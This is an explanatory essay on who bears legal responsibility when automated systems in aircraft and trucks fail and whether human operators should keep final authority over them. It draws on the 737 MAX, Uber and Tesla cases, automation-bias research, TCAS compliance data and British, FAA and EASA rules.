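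Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. They said he had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA, and had not corrected his account. The FAA group that decided on pilot training then left MCAS out of its report. Forkner's lawyers said Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and the government was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of wire fraud after less than two hours of deliberation.

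A fraud charge spared prosecutors from having to prove what had caused the crashes, but they had to prove that Forkner meant to deceive, which is harder to show than carelessness. The engineers who let MCAS depend on a single sensor had made a worse mistake, but they were not the ones giving the FAA assurances about training. When a design causes a crash, American prosecutors may therefore charge the person who described it to the regulator but not its designers.

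In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then made a new agreement that spared Boeing a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 over the objections of victims' families.

### Two car drivers and a truck driver

The best-known American prosecutions of people supervising road automation involve cars. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 40 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark. The test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

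The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking off when its own system was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Because of the plea, prosecutors did not have to prove that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg, and no jury considered how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

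Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in December 2019 when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in the Honda. A Tesla engineer testified that Riad had a hand on the steering wheel, but data from the car showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023.

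Although neither Vasquez nor Riad was driving a truck, the reasoning about responsibility in their cases also applies to truck drivers. Both had to watch the road, and the automation did not remove that duty. Vasquez's case is closer to a truck driver's because she was at work, and her employer had chosen the equipment and the staffing. A court might expect more of a truck driver, who has professional training and is controlling a far heavier vehicle. Vasquez and Riad received probation, but a truck driver could receive a different sentence.

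In April 2019, Rogel Aguilera-Mederos's truck lost its brakes on a long descent near Denver and crashed into stopped traffic, killing four people. Automation played no part in the crash. Prosecutors stressed that he had driven past a ramp built to stop runaway trucks. A jury convicted him of vehicular homicide and other offences in 2021, and Colorado's sentencing rules produced a term of 110 years, which the governor reduced to ten. Prosecutors could apply the same reasoning when a truck's automation fails, by asking what the driver could still have done and whether the driver had ignored earlier signs of the fault.

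### Losing a pilot certificate

The FAA can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate without a criminal case. If the pilot appeals, the FAA only has to prove that the violation more likely than not occurred, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. An acquittal therefore doesn't prevent a suspension, since evidence that leaves a jury in doubt may still meet this lower standard.

Under FAA guidance quoted by Choi, flying is careless when it falls below the standard of a reasonable pilot in similar circumstances, and reckless when it shows gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. The FAA often requires only extra training when a cooperative pilot makes an honest mistake.

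A pilot normally has 20 days to appeal to the NTSB and can keep flying until it decides. If the FAA declares that safety requires immediate action, the pilot has to stop flying at once and has ten days to appeal.

The FAA revoked the certificates of both pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 six days after they flew past their destination. On 21 October 2009, the pilots were using their laptops while the autopilot flew their A320 towards Minneapolis. They stopped answering the radio for more than an hour and flew about 150 miles past the city before a flight attendant asked when they would land. Nobody was hurt. The FAA later agreed that the pilots could apply for new certificates in August 2010.

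The autopilot on flight 188 had not malfunctioned. Like Vasquez, the pilots had stopped supervising a system that depended on them. They lost their certificates, but by luck no one died, so they did not face a homicide charge.

### Losing a commercial driver's licence

A truck driver usually loses a CDL as the result of a conviction. Federal rules in 49 CFR 383.51 set the minimum periods, and the state that issued the licence applies them:

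| Conviction for conduct in a truck | First conviction | Later convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk driving, using the truck in a felony, or causing a death by negligent driving | One year, or three if carrying placarded hazardous materials | Life, though a state may reinstate some drivers after ten years |
| Texting, using a hand-held phone, reckless driving, or speeding by 15 mph or more | No disqualification | 60 days for a second within three years, 120 days for a third |

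For truck drivers, the standard of proof is the one applied by the court or tribunal that decided the original offence, whereas a single lower standard applies to pilots. Some states treat minor traffic violations as civil matters and require less proof, but a homicide charge must always be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

The federal definition of a "conviction" is broad, however, and includes a no-contest plea, the payment of a fine and sometimes a finding by an administrative tribunal. States also cannot let CDL holders use a diversion programme to keep a traffic conviction off their record. A truck driver who takes a plea deal like Riad's to avoid prison would therefore lose the CDL for at least a year. Drivers have reason to ask how a plea would affect their CDL before entering one, even for a traffic ticket. FMCSA can also disqualify a driver without a conviction if it finds that letting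 the driver continue would be an imminent hazard.

None of these rules has an exception for automation. If a Level 2 truck speeds because its software misread a sign, the driver may receive the ticket, and a second serious ticket within three years would put the driver out of work for 60 days.

### The British immunity

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes a different approach from all these cases. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", which applies when three conditions are met:

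1. The vehicle has government authorisation as an automated vehicle with a user-in-charge feature.
2. That feature is engaged.
3. The person is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.

Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* frees the user-in-charge from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives. If the system runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the user is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving. A Level 2 driver does not get this protection, because the government can authorise only vehicles that drive themselves safely and legally without a human watching.

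Section 48 sets out the exceptions to the immunity. Most importantly, a user who has not taken control by the end of the period allowed after a takeover request loses the immunity and is liable for what happens next. The user also remains liable for some parking offences. The immunity does not cover offences unrelated to how the vehicle drives, so the user must still be sober, insured and wearing a seat belt.

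Under section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, users can keep the immunity even if the government has suspended or withdrawn the vehicle's authorisation, provided they were relying on the authorisation as it stood before the change. This is sensible, as a driver can't be expected to check the authorisation before every trip.

Responsibility for the driving moves to the company that obtained the authorisation. The regulator can fine the company or order changes, and the company can commit a crime by withholding or falsifying safety information. The penalty is heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. This offence targets the kind of conduct prosecutors alleged against Forkner.

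The immunity was not yet in force in late 2026. Most of the Act's provisions on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The rest of the regime should follow from late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026). Until then, a person in the driver's seat of an automated truck in Britain should assume the ordinary driving offences apply.

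### The Law Commission on aviation

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has recommended almost the opposite for aircraft without a pilot on board. *Aviation Autonomy* (Law Commission, 2026) summarises the Commission's final report, published on 20 May 2026. The report covers drones and small passenger aircraft that take off vertically, and its recommendations would not change the position of an airline captain in the cockpit.

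Under the report's approach, anyone who can intervene in a flight is a remote pilot, even if the aircraft flies itself and they act only in exceptional cases. On commercial flights, the remote pilot would have the same responsibilities as a commander. Some people in the industry wanted a separate "flight supervisor" role for someone overseeing several aircraft. The Law Commission rejected this for now, because a supervisor could still override the system and would therefore be a remote pilot.

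A person who could take control but is not doing so would therefore be immune from driving offences on the road but fully responsible in the air. The rules differ because the road law covers only vehicles that the government has judged safe without supervision, while a remote pilot's supervision may be part of what makes the flight safe. But the aviation rule could be harsh on someone overseeing ten aircraft, who can intervene in each but cannot watch them all closely. The report leaves it to the regulator to decide whether to allow such oversight and what safeguards to require.

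The Law Commission thinks responsibility should broadly shift to the operator, meaning the company or person running the aircraft, if nobody can intervene. If aircraft are allowed to switch between remote and autonomous flight, the Commission wants the rules to specify who is responsible before, during and after each switch. Without such a rule, a remote pilot who took over seconds before a crash might face prosecution for a situation the software had created.

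The report also recommends rewriting article 265 of the Air Navigation Order, which makes it a crime to break many aviation safety rules. The Commission found the article needlessly complicated and its defences unclear, although prosecutions are rare. Ministers were due to give an interim response within six months of publication, by 20 November 2026, and a full one within a year.

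## Whether the licensed operator should keep final authority

A rule on final authority can take four main forms, ranging from letting the licensed operator overrule every system on board to letting the system decide and holding its maker responsible for the result. In experiments, people have followed automation that was plainly wrong, and in real flights they have often failed to follow it when it was probably right. The best rule therefore depends on the task, the time available and the harm that each kind of mistake would do.

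### The four options

| Option | What the operator may do | Closest existing example | Who answers for a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human always decides | Override any system at any time | Level 2 assistance in a truck | Mainly the operator and employer |
| The human decides except where seconds count | Override everything but a few named urgent functions | Resolution advisories | The operator, except for obeying a named function |
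| The system decides within set limits | Decide only outside the limits | Airbus's hard limits | Several parties, who often dispute their shares |
| The system decides and its maker answers | Take over on request, or nothing | The planned British immunity | The maker or the authorised company |

In the earlier example, a truck's emergency braking reacts to an overhead sign while a car is close behind. Under the first rule, the driver presses the accelerator and the braking stops. Under the second, the automatic braking overrides the driver for a second or two, and the driver decides everything else. Under the third, the software makes every driving decision on that stretch of motorway, and the driver takes over only when the software's approved conditions end. Under the fourth, the driver has no authority, and the manufacturer pays if the car hits the trailer.

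A rule-maker can combine these options. An Airbus captain already works under the first option when using the autopilot, the second when responding to resolution advisories, and the third when the aircraft is near a stall.

### The case for human authority

In its August 2025 paper, the European Cockpit Association calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. It argues that automated systems often fail in new or ambiguous situations, and that someone then has to notice the problem, weigh safety against the schedule and act. That person, it says, needs enough independence to resist commercial pressure. The federation doesn't oppose automation itself, but it wants systems that assist pilots and give them clear information, as well as training on problems that have no set procedure. It also warns that pilots who fear lawsuits or prosecution may hesitate when a situation is unclear.

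The federation is right about new situations, although the paper contains no accident figures and pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots employed. The Lufthansa crew whose A321 kept pushing its nose down in 2014 solved the problem by talking to engineers and switching off air data units, which the software could not have done. In its 2025 framework, the FAA similarly credits pilots with managing failures and conditions that neither the designer nor the airline anticipated, though it adds that diagnosing them can be very complex.

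OOIDA, the truckers' trade group, accepts that self-driving technology might have promise but sees serious questions about jobs and highway safety, according to Land Line's *Lawmakers scramble as driverless truck debate reignites*. Truckers' groups argue mostly for keeping a licensed person in the cab, as the human-on-board bills would require, while pilots' unions argue about what the pilot may decide. A rule could satisfy some of those bills without giving the driver power to overrule the software.

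### The case for limits

Aircraft makers argue that crews are too slow or too inconsistent when they have only seconds to respond. Airbus cites a study in which European crews failed to follow more than 40 per cent of resolution advisories correctly. It offers one function that reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace and another that helps crews follow them using the autopilot or cockpit guidance. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks From In Flight Pilot Error Persist*, a republished press report, Airbus gave the A380 and A350 automatic avoidance partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, so they keep the final decision.

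Developers of automated driving systems point out that their software does not get tired, drink or read text messages, and that they can fix one truck's mistake across the whole fleet. Supporters of Missouri's driverless vehicle bill argue that fewer human drivers could mean fewer crashes, Land Line reports. On this view, a right to override is itself dangerous, because a user who has been reading may grab the wheel in a panic.

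The best evidence for the developers comes from cars. In 2025 researchers at Waymo reported that its driverless taxis had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers in the same cities. But the company analysed its own record, and city taxis are very different from 80,000-pound trucks on an interstate. Truck developers will need much more driving to show the same for deaths. If trucks with human drivers have about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the recent American rate, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 176 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer.

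### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) challenges both sides. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its maker, even if that person had very little control over what happened. The idea develops the "liability sponge" that she and Hwang described in 2015.

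Her argument is awkward for the unions because final authority can expose operators to more blame. If a safety driver has one second to correct a swerve, the right to override does little to prevent the crash, but it gives others a reason to blame the driver. The argument is just as awkward for manufacturers. A hard limit takes a decision away from the pilot, so it is unfair to hold the pilot responsible for it. A rule that moves control to the software must therefore also move responsibility to a company.

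Experiments on how people assign blame have had mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described to participants crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. Participants mainly blamed the one that had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation*, found instead that people blamed automation more for causing a crash than they blamed a human for causing an equivalent one.

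These findings are compatible, because the first concerns crashes in which both the human and the system made mistakes. Such crashes are likely when a human supervises a system, and people may well blame the human too much for them. However, the participants read short descriptions, while jurors hear weeks of evidence. The jury in *Benavides* put 67 per cent of the blame on the driver, which fits Awad's result, but the driver had been looking for his phone on the floor.

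### People who trust a wrong instruction

The classic experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, date from the 1990s. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters first reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system gave a false fire warning during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

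Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in this kind of cockpit also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

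*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students took the place of pilots. They steered a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight short trials. Half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

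| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not mention | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall results but made them much worse at catching the rare events it missed. They also underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent. People may therefore rely on a system they don't fully trust simply because checking it takes effort. For a rule-maker, this means automation can be worth having even though its human supervisor is a weak safeguard against its mistakes.

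It matters that the students had no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias, five of which used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work like their own, including all four listed studies that found no bias. This supports the case for human authority, although the pilots in the false fire trials were also experts.

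Training may help people reject wrong advice from an automated system without making them more willing to accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of cases, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. But the cadets were no more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment did not test whether either group would notice something the AI had failed to mention, which is a large part of supervising an autopilot.

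*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that findings on whether time pressure makes people trust automation more differ from task to task, although theory suggests that it should. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A regulator therefore can't take a figure from medicine or the army and apply it to a cockpit.

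### Crews who do not follow advisories

Resolution advisories provide the best field evidence on the opposite mistake. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, covering more than nine million flight hours. Shieff's figure of 38 per cent correct responses comes from this study. The researchers could assess 1,032 of the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

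| Crew's response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Right direction but too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Too strong | 5% | 11% | 20% |

Each column includes only advisories that lasted that long, so the columns cover different groups of crews. The first column makes crews look worse than they are. International guidance gives a pilot five seconds to react, and changing from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute takes another 3.1 seconds at the expected acceleration. A pilot who did everything right would therefore still narrowly fail at eight seconds.

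Of the 348 "opposite" responses at eight seconds, 315 were to instructions to level off. Crews usually get these instructions while climbing or descending fast, and some crews may have been levelling off late rather than doing the opposite of what the system advised.

Crews' responses to climb and descend advisories are more worrying, because extra time did not help. After 12 seconds, crews had responded correctly to 21 per cent of climb advisories and 31 per cent of descend advisories. About half of pilots did not reach the required rate even when the researchers allowed a "generous" margin, FlightGlobal reports. Above 29,000 feet, crews had correctly followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories after eight seconds. Pilots often say they ignore an advisory because they can see the other aircraft, but that is harder at high altitude.

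Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when crews followed the advisory correctly. American compliance rates from about a decade earlier were higher but still poor. According to NBAA (2012), the US business aviation association, an FAA official estimated that crews complied with 65 to 70 per cent of advisories that required a manoeuvre. The FAA did not know why crews had not complied with the rest.

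One possible reason is that many advisories are unnecessary. Olszta and Olson, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, examined 36,689 American advisories to find out whether some were nuisance alerts triggered by aircraft that were safely apart. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports an experiment in which student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, while their simulated flying improved. They seem to have saved their attention for flying, which is sensible when an alert is unreliable but dangerous if the habit carries over to reliable alerts.

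Pilots' organisations do not defend this record. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* is a joint reminder about responding to advisories, issued by the international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers after an earlier edition of the Eurocontrol study. Pilots' organisations therefore already accept the second option for at least one system.

### Systems that act first

The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with automatic ground collision avoidance since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At almost the last moment when recovery is possible, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a dive. The Air Force and the manufacturer credit it with saving more than ten pilots. There was no comparison group, but an unconscious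 pilot heading for the ground cannot recover the aircraft without such a system.

The pilot can override the system at any time. This reduces safety very little, since a pilot who has passed out will not touch the controls. The designers also ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, so the system rarely acts when a pilot would object. It therefore protects incapacitated pilots while taking little authority from other pilots. However, few civil systems have such a clear sign that the human has failed.

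It is harder to decide whether truck drivers should be able to override automatic emergency braking. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 2,000 crashes involving trucks from 62 American carriers between 2017 and 2019, over more than two billion miles. Trucks with automatic braking had 41 per cent fewer crashes in which they hit a vehicle from behind than trucks with neither braking nor warnings, and trucks with only warnings had 44 per cent fewer. The carriers chose their own equipment, so safer companies may account for part of both reductions. But if warnings did about as well as braking, most of the benefit came from getting the driver's attention, and a right to override would not have put that benefit at risk, though newer braking systems may do better.

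A driver who has final authority may not be able to use it in time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 car drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A truck at 65 mph would travel about 190 feet in 2 seconds and almost half a mile in 26. Drivers respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well.

Experiments with truck drivers are fewer and smaller. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested 22 professional drivers in a simulated platoon, a line of trucks that automation keeps close together, and found that those who had been monitoring the system responded faster. A rule that lets drivers look away and also relies on them to correct the software has conflicting aims.

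### What EASA learned about flying with one pilot

European airliners need two pilots, and manufacturers have asked EASA to consider allowing one at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen assessed this idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), using interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They assumed that the pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours at a time. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equal to a two-pilot crew's "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

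The study identified several things that a second pilot does and current technology cannot fully replace:

- **Checking decisions.** One pilot in the simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together.
- **Noticing illness.** An earlier simulation suggested that a colleague detects a pilot's incapacitation in about 90 seconds on average. No available sensor matches a colleague, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask questions.
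- **Being ready to help.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants had difficulty obeying a rule that the newly woken pilot must wait before joining in, especially when that pilot was the captain.
- **Allowing breaks.** A pilot alone has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots visit the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

Some of the results favoured the manufacturers. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just woken up, although few pilots took part. The manufacturers also had not given Rutten and colleagues full details of their planned technology. The study therefore shows that the idea has not been proved safe enough, but it does not show that the idea is unsafe. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing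 pilot without compromising safety.

A second pilot does not fully solve automation bias either. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person teams were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that an automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. The participants were students, and a trained crew with assigned roles might do better. But a second pilot seems more useful for checking a decision than for watching a reliable machine.

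According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot operations. A "Smart Cockpit" would monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload, and the agency wants it proven with two pilots first. That order is sensible because a second pilot can catch the system's mistakes while regulators learn how often they occur.

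### A test for the right to override

A simple calculation can help a rule-maker decide whether to let the operator override a particular system. Let *p* be the probability that an override is justified when the operator wants to make one. A justified override avoids harm *A*, and an unjustified one causes harm *C*.

1. If the rule forbids overriding, the operator cannot prevent the harm in the justified cases, so the expected harm is *p* × *A*.
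2. If the rule allows overriding, the harm comes from the unjustified cases, so it is (1 − *p*) × *C*.
3. The right to override lowers expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *A*.
4. Rearranging this gives ***p* > *C* / (*A* + *C*)**.

If an unjustified override does as much harm (*C*) as a justified one avoids (*A*), the operator needs to be right more than half the time, because *C* / (*A* + *C*) is 0.5. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 0.8. Suppose operators are right in 70 of 100 cases, and let *A* be one unit of harm. Forbidding the override results in 70 units of harm. Allowing it results in 30 units if *C* equals *A*, but 120 if *C* is four times as large. All the numbers in this test are illustrative.

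The probability *p* is the chance that the system is wrong when the operator overrides it, not its overall error rate. Even if the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, most overrides can be justified if the operator intervenes only when something is clearly wrong. Suppose the system makes a million decisions, 1,000 of them wrong, and the operator overrides 900 of the wrong ones. If the operator also overrides one in 1,000 of the correct decisions, there are 999 unjustified overrides and *p* is only 0.47. If the operator overrides one in 10,000 of the correct decisions, there are about 100 unjustified overrides and *p* rises to 0.9.

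So better software can weaken the case for an override even if the operator gets no worse. If the system in the second example made only 100 mistakes in a million decisions and the operator still caught nine in ten, the operator would make 90 justified overrides and about 100 unjustified ones. The probability that an override is justified would fall back to 0.47.

Following an unnecessary resolution advisory usually means a brief change of height, while ignoring a necessary one can cause a collision that destroys two aircraft. If *C* is 100 times *A*, the threshold is 0.99, so crews should obey even if most advisories are unnecessary. But if obeying would fly the aircraft into a mountain, *A* is about as large as *C* and the threshold drops to around 0.5. A ground-proximity warning would normally raise *p* well above that. The legal duty to follow an advisory, with its exception for danger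 to the aircraft, fits the test well.

When a truck brakes automatically for an overhead sign, whether the driver should have final authority depends on the driver's attention. A driver who has been watching an empty road is very likely to be right, enough to meet even a threshold of 0.8, but one who has just looked up from a phone is not. The UN rule that a driver can interrupt emergency braking only by a deliberate action helps to distinguish attentive drivers from distracted ones, though imperfectly, because a startled driver may also stamp on the accelerator.

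### What the test leaves out

The test treats *p* as fixed, but operators' skills change with practice. Inside Science describes a simulator study in which Casner and his team gave 16 pilots simple instrument failures, such as a faulty airspeed display. The pilots were good at noticing the problem but poor at working out its cause. If a rule removes the right to override, operators lose a reason to practise, and they will be less able to help when the system fails completely. Keeping the right does not solve this by itself, because an airline or carrier still has to provide the practice.

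The calculation also leaves out accountability. An operator who cannot change the outcome has less reason to check the system. The harm to people outside the vehicle is the same whoever is held responsible. Nor can the calculation show whether it is fair to punish someone for a wrong override made in two seconds. A rule-maker has to decide that separately, and Elish's argument is a reason to do so before the first crash.

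Pressure from managers can change both the number and the quality of overrides. A dispatcher who wants a load delivered may push a driver to cancel a correct warning, which lowers *p*. A carrier that penalises every override may get fewer bad ones, but drivers will also hesitate to make good ones. Unions seldom mention that hard limits avoid this problem, since a manager cannot push a driver to exceed a speed limiter that the driver is unable to override.

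Finally, the test depends on the override working, and it barely worked for the crew in the second 737 MAX crash. The manufacturer should have to show that ordinary operators can use an override in the time available.

### Where American and European policy is heading

The FAA has not chosen among the four options. Under its 2025 framework, a single aircraft could have an autopilot that the pilot must supervise and a fuel system that the pilot cannot control. The framework's strictest standard applies to automation that the pilot cannot replace. Because no one can intervene, the system must reliably find and carry out the right response in every possible operating condition. This standard would rule out many functions that work well almost all the time.

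The FAA also tells designers to treat automation as "a tool, not a person" and to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can give pilots a false idea of what a system can do. Designers should consider what information and controls a pilot would need in unforeseen conditions. The agency admits that it has no method yet for deciding which skills pilots could stop learning. Until it has one, pilots may still have to train for tasks they no longer perform.

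EASA is writing binding rules on AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

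In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper on AI to advanced automation, which it calls Level 3 (not the same as SAE's Level 3). EASA expects these systems to allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. That would move some flights towards the third or fourth option, and the agency would then have to decide who is responsible for them.

For now, cockpit AI mostly gives advice. One finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026 helps crews organise information, compare options and see what is uncertain. Ryan reports that its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That is true in law, but so were the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. Before approving such a system, a regulator should have crews use it in a simulator when its advice is wrong, and count how many notice the error.
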